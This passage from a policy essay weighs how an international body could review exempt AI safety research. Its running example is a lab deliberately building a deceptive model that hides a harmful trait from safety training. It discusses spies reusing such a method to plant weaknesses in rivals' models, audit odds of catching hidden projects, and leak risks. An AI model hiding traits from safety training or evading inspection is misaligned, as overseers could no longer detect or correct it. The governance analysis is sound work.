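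Simple rules for recognising safety research would not work here. AI Frontiers suggests permitting training that improves a model's safety scores without making it much more capable. The deceptive model would fail both tests, since its creators want it to behave badly and need it to be capable. An approved list of techniques, as in the treaty draft, would not help either if the laboratory had to invent a new way to implant the trait. Some valuable safety experiments seem harmful when described briefly, so someone has to read the plan to understand why they are worth doing.

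The choice of reviewers would also matter a great deal. An intelligence service that learned a reliable method for hiding a harmful trait from safety training could use it to plant a weakness in a model that a rival government or company relied on. The review team would therefore need a strict rule against using the method for anything except the review, and its members could not also work for an agency that might want it.

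The finding would be much safer to share than the method. Every AI developer would benefit from learning that standard safety training had failed to remove the trait, and nobody could learn from that alone how to implant it. At present, a laboratory might hesitate to tell its competitors even this much directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of breaking American competition law can discourage companies from exchanging safety information. A public body might ease that concern by clearing a short summary and sending it to every developer at the same time.

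### Illustration 1: finding undeclared projects

Reviewing declared experiments is no use if the laboratory hides the one that matters. Suppose inspectors have computing logs that the laboratory cannot alter. The logs list 40 projects, but the laboratory's declarations actually cover only 36 of them. The logs show only each job's name, the chips it used and how long it ran, so the inspectors can't tell from them which four projects are undeclared. They would have to read the code and talk to the staff, and they have time to do this for only ten projects, chosen at random.

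The chance that they miss all four is C(36,10)/C(40,10), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This comes to about 30%, so the probability of finding at least one undeclared project is:

1 − C(36,10)/C(40,10) ≈ 70%

Examining 20 projects would raise the figure to about 95%. But if the laboratory had hidden only one project, an audit of ten would have a 25% chance of finding it. Four audits, each with a new random selection, would together have a 68% chance. That may be enough to deter a company that would lose its exemption if caught, but perhaps not a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

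These figures assume that the inspectors have the full list of 40 projects. If the laboratory wrote the list itself, it could leave out the four projects, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong even if they examined all of the remaining 36. Outsiders couldn't calculate the chance of detection because they wouldn't know how many projects were missing. The testing institutes are in that position today, since they learn about unreleased models mainly when developers offer them for testing.

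Even a good list would omit work on chips the inspectors did not know about, and a laboratory could hide a banned experiment inside a declared one.

### Illustration 2: the risk of a leak

If each office that receives a secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n offices.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
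|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |

A channel with three recipients would roughly match the treaty draft, where the recipients are a technical body, the United States and China. A channel with twenty would be closer to an organisation that sent full details to many of its members, as the chemical treaty permits.

The 2% is invented, and no one has good data for a real figure. It is also doubtful that leaks at different offices would be independent. If several offices used the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Leaks would then cluster, which lowers the chance of any leak in a given year but raises the number of offices affected when one happens.

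The illustration also leaves out the risk that the laboratory itself leaks, which gives the argument from AI Frontiers some force. If the laboratory alone had a 20% chance of a leak each year, adding two recipients would raise the total risk only to 23%, but adding twenty would raise it to 47%. So even someone who thinks laboratories are already insecure has reason to keep the number of recipients small.

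Inspectors need a complete list of computing jobs to catch undeclared projects, and they need a project's code and methods to judge it. The list reveals fairly little about how any job works, so an agreement could share it widely and show the code and methods to only a few people at the laboratory.

### The case that the agreements can grow

Supporters of building on the testing agreements can point first to staff at the American and British institutes who have spent years trying to bring out the hidden abilities of unreleased models. A reviewer would need that skill to tell a genuine evaluation from an attempt to build a better model, and it's hard to learn from a manual. If an accident suddenly persuaded governments to limit AI development, the institutes could send some of these people on the first day, while a new organisation would need years to hire and train its own.

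The institutes also have procedures that work. They have handled models with reduced safeguards, exchanged a working jailbreak across the Atlantic, and privately reported flaws to companies, which then fixed them. A channel for exempt research would need procedures for all three tasks. Negotiators could start from written agreements and known mistakes, including the British institute's accident.

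Most importantly, developers have consented to testing, and inspectors learn more when a laboratory cooperates than when it resists. Five leading companies have signed agreements with the US institute, although no American law required them to. Two have since promised to admit assessors with access similar to an employee's. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

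On this view, the weaknesses of the present agreements come mostly from what governments have asked for so far. A legislature could make the agreements compulsory. Negotiators could make the trigger a computing threshold instead of the release date. Companies that wanted an exemption would have a strong reason to accept both changes.

### The case that they cannot

Critics can accept those achievements and still doubt that they lead to an international channel. The agreements worked when everyone involved wanted a safer product, but their interests would often conflict over exempt research. More tests of models due for release would not show what happens when a reviewer tells a company to stop its most promising project.

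Today's arrangements are voluntary and generally tied to a release, so they miss the developers and research that an agreement would most need to cover. They also depend heavily on one government, which has ordered a developer to cut off foreigners' access and reportedly asked two developers to withhold models from Britain. Foreign governments would have even more reason than the Federation of American Scientists to object that the NSA director both sets and applies the American standard.

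No rival state takes part in the testing agreements, and this is their largest gap as a model. We can infer little from successful exchanges between Britain and the United States about what China would show an American inspector, or what the United States would show a Chinese one. The experience of the institutes' staff would not help much, since a Chinese laboratory would still distrust their ties to intelligence services.

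The institutes' experience is also more limited than it sounds. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no public or private institution has evaluated frontier AI at scale. The institutes have mostly run short tests on a few finished models at a time. Reviewing dozens of changing research projects inside several laboratories would be a different job and would need many more people.

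### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of this argument is about the word "scale". Both sides could agree that the testers' skills are useful, the voluntary terms are too weak and a treaty would need new legal powers. Their real disagreements are about how companies and rival governments would behave once those powers existed.

It is uncertain whether developers would keep cooperating when doing so could hurt them. Supporters expect developers to stay open because the exemption would be valuable. Critics expect companies to call in their lawyers as soon as a report could make them lose a project. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI could provide early evidence, particularly if an assessor publishes something damaging and the company has to decide whether to renew the arrangement.

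They also disagree about whether rivals could join an existing arrangement. If trust grows through practical work, the institutes could begin with a joint American and Chinese test of a model that is already public, and move to more sensitive material later. But if the institutes' national ties make them unacceptable from the start, those early tests would take time that governments could have spent on a neutral inspectorate. Arms control history gives some support to both views. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's sites without a neutral body, but under a treaty written for that purpose, and neither country had to admit the other to its weapons laboratories.

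Expectations about timing probably matter as much as either of these. Someone who thinks a limit on AI development is a decade away can reasonably prefer a new international organisation with its own staff and rules, while someone who expects a crisis within two years will see the staff of the existing institutes as the only people available, whichever government they work for.

Even if the supporters are right about all of this, skilled and neutral reviewers with full access could still reasonably disagree about whether the experiment in the deceptive model example was worth its risks. Institute staff have had little practice making that decision under the testing agreements, because the institutes have measured what models can do and left developers to decide what to build.
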